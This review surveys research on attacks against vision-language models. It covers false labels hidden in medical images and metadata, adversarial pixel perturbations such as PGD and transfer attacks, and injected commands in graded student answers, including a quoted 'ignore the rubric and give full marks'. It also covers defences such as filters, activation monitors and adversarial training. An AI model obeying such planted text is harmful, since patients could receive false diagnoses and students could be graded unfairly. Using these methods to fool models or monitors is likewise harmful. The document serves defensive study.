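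A more serious objection is that the 2024 models are long out of date. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in April 2026 through their ordinary consumer websites. They used 52 magnified images of skin, half showing melanomas and half harmless moles. To each image they added a single word stating the opposite of the true diagnosis, either in a corner of the image, in the file's metadata (the descriptive data stored with the picture), or in both. Accuracy fell from about 60% to between 0% and 2%, wherever they put the word.

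These models were poor at the task even without false labels. Guessing would have scored 50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas when no false label was present. The experiment is therefore better evidence that one word can decide a model's answer than that it can destroy real diagnostic skill. Güler and colleagues call it a worst case because the attacker has to know each diagnosis to reverse it. Someone who only wanted to hide cancers could label every image benign without knowing any diagnosis. The metadata result is a particular problem for anyone checking the picture because nothing visible changes, though the researchers couldn't establish how the metadata reached the models.

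Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, ran a larger test on two smaller open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-Med-7B. They placed faint false labels on skin lesions in 344 photographs. Accuracy, averaged over cancers and harmless lesions, fell from 74% to 38%.

EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden research centre where several of the pen-mark study's team work, suggests in its statement *Potential weakness of popular AI models* that models trained specifically on pathology images would presumably be less prone to the error seen in that study. In the skin experiment, medical training gave no visible protection. With the most vulnerable set-up, LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, gave consistent wrong answers in 48% of cases, compared with 40% for the general model. Part of that gap may be because LLaVA-Med was worse at using the software tools in the test.

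Jan Clusmann and Jakob Nikolas Kather co-wrote the oncology, pen-mark and surgical studies, so those three are not fully independent. Different researchers ran the two skin studies, which is another reason they are useful.

No published experiment appears to have repeated these medical attacks on the leading models of late 2026. Some newer models resist commands well, as Haiku 5.5 did in the document tests by Liu and colleagues. But a model that has learned to ignore commands may still accept a false label, and nothing in the April results suggests that this problem was close to being solved.

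Nearly all the medical tests also used single still images. A radiologist normally reviews a series of scan slices and compares them with older scans. A model given the same material would have more evidence against a false label, but an attacker would also have more images in which to hide one. The surgical clips are closer to real use, but they lasted about half a minute, while an operation lasts hours.

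### Second opinions and other defences

In the oncology study, Clusmann and colleagues tried three defences: a sentence reminding the model to act ethically as a medical system, a second copy of the model that looked for malicious content and corrected the first answer, and both together. None worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder cut successful attacks from 64.8% (35 of 54) to 27.8% (15 of 54). These figures count every answer that reported no disease, including cancers the model might have missed anyway, but 27.8% is still well above the 17% it had missed in unaltered images.

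In the pen-mark study, a similar sentence told the models to concentrate on the tissue and disregard labels, but accuracy with false labels and logos stayed below 7% for all three. The researchers suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have detected the earlier attack because that attack openly instructed it to make a false statement, while a label on a slide looks normal.

The second copy of the model probably failed because it received the same picture with the same text in it. To examine this problem, Paul and colleagues built an agent that looks up similar skin images in a reference collection and then asks a VLM for a diagnosis, so that the two results can be checked against each other. When the agent cropped the photograph to the lesion before the search, the false text stayed large enough to affect the search as well, and both results were wrong in 55% of all cases.

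With only two possible answers, cancer or not, two wrong results always agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. When the agent searched with the whole photograph instead, shrinking the image left the text about 3 pixels high rather than 9. The search was then right more often, and the share of cases in which both results were wrong fell to 35%. The two arrangements were almost equally accurate on clean images, so a hospital that compared only that accuracy wouldn't have noticed the difference.

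Asking the same model again doesn't help either. In tests by Güler and colleagues, the models changed their diagnosis between repeats for 15% to 25% of clean images, but with a false label they gave the same wrong answer every time in at least 98% of cases. Their average stated confidence didn't fall. A user who relied on consistency or confidence would therefore trust the manipulated answers more than the answers for clean images.

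Checking images for text before they reach the model is more promising. In the study by Paul and colleagues, a standard text detector caught 83% of the altered skin photographs and wrongly flagged about 5% of the clean ones. This would be harder with microscope slides or X-rays, because the detector would also flag every legitimate note. It would also miss words in the metadata, which the hospital would have to remove separately.

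Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, tested this on the open model Gemma-3-27B with 19 images from the oncology study. The images contained faint text with instructions to write a reassuring summary that left out diagnoses. Another model translated Gemma's internal activity into plain language, and a separate AI judge looked for signs of manipulation. The judge detected 18 of 19 cases from the translations with one version of the attack and 15 of 19 with another. It detected only 4 and 6, respectively, from Gemma's answers alone.

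In a related test with text documents, a disguised instruction made Gemma recommend a particular blood pressure drug in all 50 cases, and the judge detected only 7 of them from the translations. Hauke and colleagues also haven't tested the method against attackers who know about the monitor and try to evade it. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital that uses a closed commercial model would depend on the company to run the monitor.

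### From the scanner to the model

All these experiments assume that someone has already altered the image. How hard that is depends on the route the image takes. Hospitals exchange scans using DICOM, an international standard whose files combine the picture with data about the patient and the equipment. They keep the files in a picture archive, or PACS, from which other systems can fetch them over the network. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) lists the scanner, the archive, and cloud storage and transmission as places where an attacker could alter an image.

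Researchers have already shown that some of this is possible. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Mirsky and colleagues altered DICOM images to add or remove signs of lung cancer. It also describes work by Dameff and colleagues, who intercepted and changed messages in HL7, another standard that hospital systems use to exchange data. Other researchers found DICOM systems that anyone could reach over the internet. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) mainly concerns the patient data that such systems expose. The DICOM standard also includes a command for storing new files, as *DICOMHawk* (2026) explains, so a system that accepted this command from strangers would let them add images as well.

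An attacker may not need to enter the hospital's network. Clusmann and colleagues point out that many scans come from outside imaging practices, sometimes on an unprotected CD or DVD. Hospitals also often send images to an outside company that runs the VLM, and a malicious browser extension could change the request on the way. Zhang and colleagues consider the link between the endoscopy equipment and the model the most likely point of attack in the operating room, particularly if the model runs in the cloud.

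Encryption and digital signatures protect against some of these attacks. A signature made at the scanner lets the hospital detect any later change to the file. It doesn't help if the text was already in the image when it was signed, for example as a pen mark or because a dishonest imaging clinic added it. Nor does it help if a browser extension adds the text after the hospital has checked the file.

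### Why an attacker might choose this over ransomware

Criminals who get into a hospital's network can already make money by locking its files and demanding payment. Clusmann and colleagues name cybercriminals, blackmailers, malicious insiders and political actors as possible attackers, and Zhang and colleagues name ransomware gangs and hostile states. Neither group reports anyone using hidden text against a hospital, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of how common such attacks are.

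A gang that only wants money would probably do better with ransomware than with text hidden in scans. A hospital notices ransomware at once and can't treat patients normally until it recovers its files, whereas hidden text works only while it goes unnoticed. A blackmailer could still hide text in some scans, reveal one as proof and demand payment to identify the rest. The hospital might have to recheck thousands of reports, and restoring a backup wouldn't correct decisions doctors had already made.

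Secrecy matters more to someone who wants to harm a particular patient, or to a state that wants doctors to lose trust in their systems. An attacker with full access to the archive could also alter the anatomy in the scan, as Mirsky and colleagues did, and that might deceive the radiologist as well as the model. Adding text takes much less skill, but it leaves the anatomy intact, so anyone who looks at the scan can still find the tumour. The evidence is mixed on whether doctors would catch the error.

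Some people would gain from a specific false answer but not from ransomware. The drug experiment by Hauke and colleagues suggests a commercial motive, since a seller could profit if a model favoured its product without users noticing. Patients have the easiest access, since they sometimes carry their own scans from one clinic to another. A patient who wanted a false finding for an insurance claim could add a label to the file at home, without breaking into any computer system.

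## Experiments with altered pixels in medical images

Attackers can also use adversarial perturbations, which change a model's answer without adding any words to the image, so a text detector does not catch them. These attacks take more skill than typing a false label, and their success depends heavily on how much access the attacker has to the model.

### How small changes add up

Researchers usually write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

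maximise L(θ, x + δ, q, y) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and q is the question that comes with it. The list of changes is δ (delta), and δᵢ is the change to pixel value i. The correct answer is y, and θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. L is the loss, which grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The limit on how much any one pixel value may change is ε (epsilon). Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and *Grounding-Driven Attack* sets a typical limit of 8 on that scale.

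There are too many possible values of δ to try them all, so attackers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD). They calculate the gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it slightly would increase or decrease the loss. They then move every value one small step in the direction that increases the loss, and cut back any change that exceeds ε (the "projection"). Because the best direction shifts as the image changes, they recalculate the gradient after each step. *Grounding-Driven Attack* takes 100 such steps. The method is called "descent" because its standard version reduces the loss, although attackers use it to increase the loss.

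A simplified example shows how such small changes can alter a diagnosis. Suppose a model adds up evidence from 10,000 pixels and classifies a mole as malignant if the total is above zero. Raising a pixel by one level increases the total by 0.0001 for some pixels and decreases it by 0.0001 for others. An attacker lowers every pixel of the first kind by one level and raises the rest by one level, so every change reduces the total. Together the changes subtract 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, so a malignant mole that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the model classifies it as harmless. Changing each pixel by one level at random would typically move the total by only about 0.01, because most of the changes would cancel out.

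Real models don't just add up pixels, so the attacker has to keep recalculating, but they also give the attacker more values to change. An image for Gemma 3 has more than 800,000 pixels, each with three colour values. The contrast with random changes also holds in practice. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* that random noise with the same maximum size as their attack had almost no effect.

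The method isn't only useful to attackers, since a school could alter images of exam questions in the same way to deter cheating.

### Early attacks and the billing motive

Researchers showed that altered images could fool medical AI well before hospitals had VLMs. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson and Kohane (2018) successfully attacked image classifiers in three clinical fields, both with and without access to the models' internals. *Science* then published a policy article, *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019). Its main example, as described in Cosmos' *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack*, is a set of harmless moles that a classifier called malignant with 100% confidence after the researchers altered the images.

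The article's classifiers are now more dated than its argument about motive, which concentrates on fraud by people inside the health system who want to be paid. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of such attacks in eye medicine, summarises one hypothetical case. Official guidelines often require coverage of a procedure if the patient meets certain criteria. If a model checks those criteria, a clinic that wants to bill for the procedure has a reason to alter the image. The clinic already has access to the image, as does a patient who carries their own scans.

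The review also lists technical reasons why attacks are easier in medicine. Medical images are highly standardised, so an attack doesn't have to survive changes in lighting or position. Many medical systems have the same basic architecture, so an attack on one is more likely to work on another. In borderline cases, experts may disagree about the right answer, which makes it hard to prove that an answer is false.

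A dishonest clinic has simpler options, such as submitting another patient's scan. Altering pixels would make sense mainly if the insurer checked for reused images or also had a person look at the scan. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), where two of the article's authors worked, acknowledged that adversarial examples had not yet had much impact outside the laboratory.

### Attacks with full access

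White-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model, give the highest success rates. In *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) attacked MedGemma, Google's downloadable medical model, with images of 18 confirmed cancers. Their white-box attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. If a hospital runs MedGemma unmodified, an attacker can therefore prepare the image on their own copy of the model and needs only one chance to submit it.

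Wang and colleagues measured how much it helps an attacker to have the exact image in advance. They attacked UNI2-h, a pathology model that converts pictures of tissue into numerical descriptions. A simple classifier then used these descriptions to identify the type of tissue, and it was right about 97% of the time without an attack.

| Changes calculated for | Accuracy on the images used in the calculation | Accuracy on new images |
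|---|---|---|
| Each image separately | 0% | 95% |
| All images of one tissue type | 1% | 30% |
| All images | 14% | 12% |

Changes made for one image were very effective on that image but had almost no effect on others. The pattern in the last row is more worrying for a hospital, because an attacker could use it on patient images they had never seen. Malicious software in a scanner or an archive could add the same pattern to every file. The researchers needed only 900 training images and about 13 minutes to calculate the pattern.

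But this universal pattern disrupts the model's description of the tissue without steering it towards any particular wrong answer, so it would suit a saboteur better than a fraudster, who needs a specific diagnosis. It also changed pixel values by up to 20 levels, more than twice the limit in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, although Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals.

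### Attacks through queries

Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent these attacks. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an attacker who can only send images and see the model's scores for possible next tokens. The attacker sends slightly different versions of an image and works out from the scores which changes help. The search favours patterns that vary gradually across the image, which leaves far fewer numbers to adjust than changing every pixel separately.

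The study tested MedGemma in two sizes and a small general model, Qwen3-VL 4B, on multiple-choice medical questions with images such as X-rays, tissue samples and ECGs. The attack turned more than 40% of correct answers into wrong ones. This measure excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway, unlike the total miss rates in the oncology experiments by Clusmann and colleagues. The attack worked better when it could change colours rather than only brightness, so greyscale scans may be somewhat harder targets than photographs of skin.

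Many attackers cannot get the token scores this attack needs, because consumer chatbots normally show only the finished text. Some services for software developers also provide the scores. A company could withhold them or look for accounts that send long runs of nearly identical scans, but neither measure would help against an attacker who never queries the model.

### Attacks prepared on other models

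*Grounding-Driven Attack* includes a transfer attack on chest X-rays. The researchers altered 100 images, 25 each of normal lungs, COVID-19, other viral pneumonia and lung opacity (an abnormal pale area). They then asked GPT-4.1 to diagnose them, without having sent it any trial images, and it was wrong for 61%. In one case, its diagnosis changed from a correct finding of lung opacity to COVID-19, which it reported with high confidence and a description of features typical of the disease.

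The 61% counts every wrong diagnosis as a success, and the study doesn't give GPT-4.1's error rate on the original X-rays. Someone guessing among four equally common categories would be wrong 75% of the time, so GPT-4.1 could well have made many of these mistakes without the attack. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the damage done by the attack. GPT-4.1 is an old model by now, but newer ones are vulnerable too. A strengthened version of the attack spoiled 81.7% of GPT-5.4's captions for ordinary photographs, as judged by another model.

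*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) presents MedFocusLeak, an attack that leaves the medically important part of an image untouched. It first finds that region, then changes pixel values only in patches of the background, by up to 16 levels. It chooses changes that draw the model's attention away from the disease and towards the altered patches. The researchers prepared the attack on four versions of CLIP, a widely used image encoder, and tested it on six VLMs with 1,000 medical images. In one example, a model that had reported a possible brain tumour in the original MRI scan described the altered scan as completely normal.

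A language model scored how false but plausible the diagnosis was after each attack, and the researchers combined this with a measure of how similar the altered image remained to the original. The combined score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.67 for the open model InternVL and 0.41 for GPT-5. The latter does not mean that GPT-5 gave a wrong diagnosis 41% of the time. The advantage over earlier attacks is unclear because the paper's text gives 0.225 as the best rival score on GPT-5, while its results table includes a rival with 0.33.

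The results show a clear trade-off between strength and concealment. On Qwen2.5-VL, the language model's score rose from 0.43 when the attack could change pixels by 4 levels to 0.57 with 8 and 0.74 with 16, while the images became less like the originals. Cropping a scan to the suspicious area should remove all of MedFocusLeak's changes, but it would do little against *Grounding-Driven Attack*, which concentrates its changes on the parts of an image that a caption would mention.

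The universal pathology pattern affected some models much more than others. Wang and colleagues calculated it on UNI2-h. It cut the accuracy of Virchow2, another pathology model, from 97% to 26%, but that of CONCH, which matches images with text, only from 96% to 79%. They then made a new pattern for CONCH and used it against SlideChat, a VLM that answers questions about whole slides and relies on CONCH to process images. SlideChat's overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. Its accuracy on whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, which affects breast cancer treatment, fell from 79% to 61%. Results for image models alone are therefore a poor guide to how much an attack would harm a complete VLM, at least when the attack aims at no particular answer.

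### Hidden text and altered pixels compared

Shiroshima and Takemoto tested both kinds of attack on images of the same cancers. They inserted instructions into the prompt or the image, and separately used three other models to alter the pixels.

| Model | Success with planted instructions | Success with altered pixels (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 38% | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 6% |
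| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69% | 17% |

The two attacks rank the models differently. MedGemma resisted planted instructions best but was the second most vulnerable to altered pixels, while Claude 4.1 Opus was the most vulnerable to planted instructions and fairly resistant to altered pixels. A hospital that chose a model based on only one of these tests could therefore pick one that does badly on the other.

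With 18 cases, the study can support only the largest of these differences. If GPT-5's 44% is 8 of 18 cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 66%. Claude 4 Sonnet's 6% would be one case, with an interval from about 1% to 26%. The difference between these two is probably real. GPT-5 and MedGemma differ by just one or two patients on altered pixels, and three cases per image type are too few to compare CT with MRI.

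Shiroshima and Takemoto suggest that medical training makes a model more resistant to planted instructions, but one medical model and 18 cases are weak evidence for that. In the skin experiment by Paul and colleagues, the medical model did slightly worse than the general one.

Claude 4 Sonnet's low attack success rate may also overstate its robustness. The attack may have failed only because Claude's image encoder is unlike the three the researchers used. Transfer results can understate a model's vulnerability. MedGemma's rate was 37% when the attack was developed on other models, but more than 80% when the researchers could use MedGemma itself.

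### Failures without an attacker

Routine processing also changes pixels. Scanners produce uneven brightness, viewing software adjusts contrast, and hospitals shrink and compress files to send them. In *CoDA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated these steps and searched for the settings that did the most damage while keeping each image similar to the original. They tested four medical models that match images with descriptions, using 200 images each of brain MRI, chest X-ray and abdominal CT. Half the images in each set showed disease, so guessing would score 50%.

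Rad-CLIP's accuracy on brain MRI fell from 93% to 50.5%, and BioMed-CLIP's on chest X-rays fell from 64% to 24.5%. Scores far below 50% are a sign of the deliberate search, since careless processing would rarely push accuracy below the level of guessing. The experiment shows that an attacker could do serious damage with operations that look like those of normal hospital software, but it doesn't measure how often normal software causes such errors.

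Chen and colleagues also conclude that chains of steps do more harm than any single step. But their full search could use a single step whenever that worked best, so it was almost certain to do more harm than single steps alone.

Several VLMs also had to check whether the processed images were technically plausible. The GPT and Gemini models became less reliable and made confident mistakes. The two medical models, MedGemma and Lingshu, got none of the processed images right, so a hospital could hardly use them to screen incoming files.

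Unusual anatomy can mislead a model even when the image is unaltered. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) asked 25 VLMs simple questions about 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants. Average accuracy was 71% on the typical images and 28% on the rare ones. GPT-5 did best on the rare variants, with 44% accuracy, but scored 80% on the typical images. Three medical students scored 91% on the typical images and 83% on the rare ones. When two kidneys had fused into one, the models reported two separate kidneys 96% of the time.

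Larger models were no better on rare variants. The Qwen3-VL model with 2 billion parameters scored 25%, and the one with 235 billion scored 26%. Warning models that the anatomy might be unusual raised most models' scores by 4 to 14 percentage points. When researchers offered "unsure" as an answer, leading models chose it for only 2.5% of the rare images.

About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, one form of this fusion, so a busy hospital will see these errors regularly even without an attack. A cheat could also search many scans for one that the model already misreads, which is easier than using PGD.

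### Defences and their costs

Developers can train models on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. At each step they run the attack and then adjust the weights so that the model answers correctly anyway:

minimise over θ the average of [max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, q, y)]

The inner part is the attacker's problem described earlier, and the outer part is the developer's response. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) applied this to the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B, using about 89,000 pairs of medical images and questions for training and testing. The two trained versions in the table write out their reasoning before answering.

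| Version of Qwen3-VL-4B | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 78% | 60% |
| Ordinary medical training | 94% | 25% |
| SafeMed-R1 | 91% | 84% |

A version with ordinary training that answered directly did much the same, falling from 95% on clean images to 26% under attack. Ordinary medical training thus made the model far better on clean images but far worse under attack than it was without medical training. A hospital that tested its adapted model only on clean images would not detect this vulnerability.

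SafeMed-R1 lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 2.8 percentage points, which means 28 more wrong answers per 1,000. By these figures, the defence reduces total errors only if attackers alter more than about 4.5% of all images. Few hospitals would expect that many attacks, so the defence is justified only if the errors an attacker chooses do more harm than ordinary ones. Training also took 192 hours for each type of image instead of 144, on 16 high-end processors.

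The 84% accuracy was also measured against the type of attack the model had trained on. Pramana and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test other kinds of attack, or attackers who adapt to the defence by targeting the model's reasoning. Their attack may not have been very strong. It left the ordinary model right a quarter of the time, while Wang and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% when they attacked each image separately. It also lowered MedGemma's accuracy by only 14 points. In training, it used five steps, compared with 100 in *Grounding-Driven Attack*. SafeMed-R1 is good evidence that adversarial training helps, but an attacker who knew about the defence might push its accuracy well below 84%.

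SafeMed-R1 also includes a method that offers a mathematical guarantee, called randomised smoothing. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, asks the model about each and gives the most common answer. No change smaller than R can then alter that answer, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the shares of copies that give the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on a bell curve. R is the size of the whole change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With σ = 0.25 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.32. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about a fifth of one level per value, while the attacks above changed values by 8 levels or more. Pramana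 and colleagues report no guaranteed results for their model and describe the computation needed to run a large VLM so many times as an unsolved problem.

Wang and colleagues tested one defence against an attacker who knew about it. Blurring the images removed most of the universal pattern's effect, but it also removed fine detail that pathologists need. When they recalculated the pattern with the blur included, accuracy fell sharply again. Another defence, which adds specially trained inputs called robustness tokens to the model, raised UNI2-h's accuracy under attack only from 12% to 14%. It lowered the accuracy of a different model, Prov-GigaPath, from 49% to 10%.

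Detection worked better, with the larger of two detectors catching 99.8% of the altered images and wrongly flagging 0.5% of clean ones. Each image was a small patch of tissue, and a whole slide can contain thousands. A clean slide of 5,000 patches would set off about 25 alarms, while a slide with the pattern on every patch would set off nearly 5,000, so a laboratory could easily tell them apart. If an attacker altered only a few important patches, they would be much harder to find among the false alarms. The researchers don't report a test against a pattern designed to evade the detector.

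If the detector flags a slide, Wang and colleagues recommend scanning the glass again. A clean second scan means someone altered the digital file. If the second scan also looks altered, the laboratory can scan a slide it knows to be clean to find out whether the scanner or the patient's slide is at fault. A CT department has no glass slide to rescan, and repeating the CT scan would expose the patient to more radiation, so the department would need an untouched copy of the original file.

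## Experiments on automated grading and exams

Most attacks on medical images require the attacker to gain access to the file before the model processes it. Pupils can attack a model that grades their work without gaining such access, because they produce the work themselves. They can also use a model to answer exam questions for them. Researchers have tested both kinds of misuse, but the main grading experiments used typed answers, so their results apply only partly to photographed work.

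### Grading handwriting

*From Handwriting to Feedback* (Aisyah, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) tested AI grading on 646 handwritten answer sheets in mathematics and English from fourth-grade pupils at six Indonesian primary schools. GPT-4o transcribed each sheet, and a language model then graded the transcript using the teachers' rubric. When GPT-4o did both jobs, its total scores differed from the teachers' by 8.2 points out of 100 in mathematics and 11.7 in English. When teachers typed out the answers instead, the differences fell to 1.5 and 7.9. Most of the error in mathematics came from reading the handwriting, and GPT-4o transcribed only 25% of the short mathematics answers exactly.

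In English, the grading itself was also unreliable. Even with the teachers' transcripts, GPT-4o's total scores were off by 0.8 points for urban schools and 23.1 for rural ones. The errors for individual pupils are probably larger, because marks that were too high seem to have cancelled out marks that were too low. The paper calls these figures mean absolute errors, but for GPT-4o's grading of English essays it reports 7.2 points for urban pupils, 5.2 for rural pupils and only 2.7 for everyone together. A true mean absolute error for the whole group must lie between 5.2 and 7.2.

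GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably read handwriting better. The Bangladesh Accreditation Council funded *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) as part of a project on automated exam marking at universities. A school that is used to automated marks being off by several points may not notice when a pupil has manipulated one.

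### Adding text to an answer

The simplest manipulation is to leave a weak answer as it is and add text addressed to the grader. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important** You should give me full credits!*, measured how well this works. They assumed a student who submits each answer once, sees only the final score and doesn't know the rubric or which model does the grading. The student may not know the questions in advance, so the researchers looked for one piece of text that would raise the score on any question. They used 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each.

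They tried three kinds of added text:

- Short commands told the grader, for example, to ignore the rubric and give full marks. Any student could write one.
- AI-written commands came from another model, which tried out each version on practice questions and revised it according to the scores.
- Faked examples were 32 invented cases of grading, each of which gave full marks whatever the quality of the answer. Real graders often receive genuine examples that show them how strict to be, and the faked ones imitate these.

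The researchers measured the average score gain, which can be written as:

average score gain = (1/N) × Σ [f(a′ᵢ) − f(aᵢ)] / Rᵢ

Here f is the score the model gives, aᵢ is a student's original answer and a′ᵢ is the same answer with the added text. N is the number of answers, and Rᵢ is the range of possible scores for the question. If the added text raises an answer's score from 1 to 3 on a scale of 0 to 3, the gain is 2/3, or 67% of the scale. The attack success rate in this study is the share of answers whose score rose at all.

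The average success rate was 56.9% across all models, subjects and kinds of text, but rates varied so much between the five grading models that this average is a poor guide to what would happen in a particular school. The table shows success rates for short commands and faked examples, with and without the two defences the researchers tested. The first column of results gives the four subject areas equal weight.

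| Grading model | Short command, no defence | Short command, warning | Short command, filter | Faked examples, warning | Faked examples, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 77% | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

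Short commands raised every score Llama gave, by an average of 40% to 83% of the scale depending on the subject. Llama must therefore have given none of the original answers full marks, so either most of the answers were imperfect or Llama marked strictly. Short commands succeeded 5% of the time against Claude, which may be random variation between gradings, since Claude's average score fell in two of the four subject areas. But Claude was much more vulnerable to faked examples, which succeeded 40% of the time even when its instructions included a warning.

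Attacks with the same success rate can raise scores by very different amounts. With a warning in place, faked examples raised 73% of the scores from both GPT-5 mini and Llama, but the average gain was 12% of the scale for GPT-5 mini and 30% for Llama. A gain of 12% might lift a student over a grade boundary, and a gain of 30% could turn a clear fail into a pass.

AI-written commands generally worked less well than the short ones. The researchers suggest that a score alone doesn't show the attacking model why a command failed, so the model has little information for revising it. This is a reason for schools not to let students resubmit work repeatedly and watch the score change. Hiding the score until the end wouldn't stop short commands, though, because they need no feedback.

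### Warnings and filters

The warnings were instructions to the grading model. One version marked where the student's answer began and ended, and told the model to treat everything between the markers as untrusted. Others told it to check for manipulation or to use only the official rubric. The warnings changed scores on honest work by less than 1%. But attacks still succeeded more than 30% of the time against most models other than Claude, and the warnings made practically no difference to how often the faked examples worked on Qwen.

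A warning may work better when it comes before the student's answer. Li, Filippov and colleagues measured Qwen's attention to an injected command, meaning the weight the model's internal calculations gave it. The boundary warning, placed before the answer, reduced attention to the command by 54.5%. Warnings placed after the answer reduced it by about 28% and 32%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the warnings also differed in wording and the researchers looked at only one small model.

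The filter was a separate model, PIGuard, which checked each answer for injected instructions before grading. It caught 94% of the answers with short commands and 78% of those with faked examples. Another filter caught 96% of the short commands but only 3% of the faked examples. This second filter had evidently learned to recognise familiar attacks, so a high detection rate on known attacks is weak evidence that a filter will catch new ones.

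A filter can also lead to false accusations. PIGuard's results on short commands imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.4% of honest answers. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 answers contain a short command. The filter would catch about 940 of them, but it would also flag nearly 400 honest answers, so almost three in ten flagged answers would be honest. A school could reasonably have a teacher read every flagged answer, but it shouldn't punish a student because of the flag alone.

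Li, Filippov and colleagues gave each flagged answer the score it would have had without the added text. A school doesn't know that score, so someone would have to remove the text or mark the answer by hand. Matching the filter results in the table would therefore take some human work that the experiment didn't require.

### An attacker with more control

In *GradingAttack*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assumed a more powerful attacker, who can change the whole prompt the grading model receives, including the question and the reference solution. They tested seven open models that graded answers only as correct or incorrect. Four of the five question sets had no real student answers, so 42 language models acting as students wrote most of the answers.

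One attack told the model to play a role in which it had to give a particular verdict. On average, this produced the desired verdict 38% to 49% of the time, depending on the question set. Another attack used the model's internals to calculate a string of 20 tokens that pushed it towards the desired verdict. This white-box attack takes far more skill and computing power, but it succeeded only 15% to 28% of the time.

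An ordinary student's attack would probably succeed less often than the role-play results suggest. On questions from China's college entrance exam, the attack succeeded 49% of the time when the text came at the end of the whole prompt, but only 15% to 30% of the time when it came next to the student's answer, the only part a student controls. Someone who runs the grading software could put the text at the end.

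*GradingAttack* counts how often the model gives the grade the attacker wanted, and treats unchanged overall accuracy as a sign that the attack is well hidden. Li, Filippov and colleagues are therefore not quite right to criticise the study for measuring success only as a loss of grading accuracy when students want higher scores. An attacker can keep accuracy steady by turning some wrong answers into right ones and some right answers into wrong ones. The second change would harm honest students, and a school that monitored only overall accuracy might miss it.

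However, the most successful attacks were poorly hidden. On one set of science questions, role-play attacks made Qwen2.5-14B give the desired grade 99.9% of the time. The published concealment score implies that the model's accuracy fell by roughly half. A teacher who re-marked 20 of those answers would almost certainly notice the errors.

### From typed answers to paper

Milani, Franzoni and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Is Fooled*, also studied students who hide instructions in exam answers, and warned that teachers can easily miss such manipulation. How well these instructions would work on a photographed exam paper probably depends on how the grading system is built. In the system that Aisyah and colleagues tested, one model transcribes the page and another grades the transcript, so a command written on the page would reach the grader as typed text, the form in which short commands worked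 so well. The first model might misread the command, but a pupil could make that less likely by printing it in clear capitals.

A VLM that grades an image of the exam paper directly may be harder to fool than one that grades a transcript. In the document tests by Liu, Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B followed some kinds of planted command much less often in images than in text. If this also holds for exam papers, transcribing the page first would remove some of the protection. But pupils may be able to overcome it by writing the command in large letters.

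Faked examples would be much less practical on paper, because a student would have to copy out 32 graded answers during the exam. The results for short commands are therefore more relevant to handwritten work, and these ranged from 5% to 100% depending on the model. Spot checks by teachers are also more useful for handwritten work, because anyone who reads the script will see a handwritten command, whereas a student can hide one in a typed file by using white text on a white background.

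### Smart glasses in a university exam

Smart glasses can let an exam candidate show questions to a VLM and receive the answers unnoticed. A camera in the frame photographs the page, a phone sends the picture to the model, and the answer appears on a small display in the lens.

Tangermann's *Students Renting Smart Glasses to Cheat on Tests* reports that Meng Zili and Zhang Jun at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology connected a pair of Rokid glasses to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and tested them on an undergraduate exam in computer communication networks. The answers scored 92.5 out of 100. According to Liu's *AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams. Test-obsessed Asia is ground zero*, the class of over 100 students averaged 72, and the glasses' score would have been among the top five.

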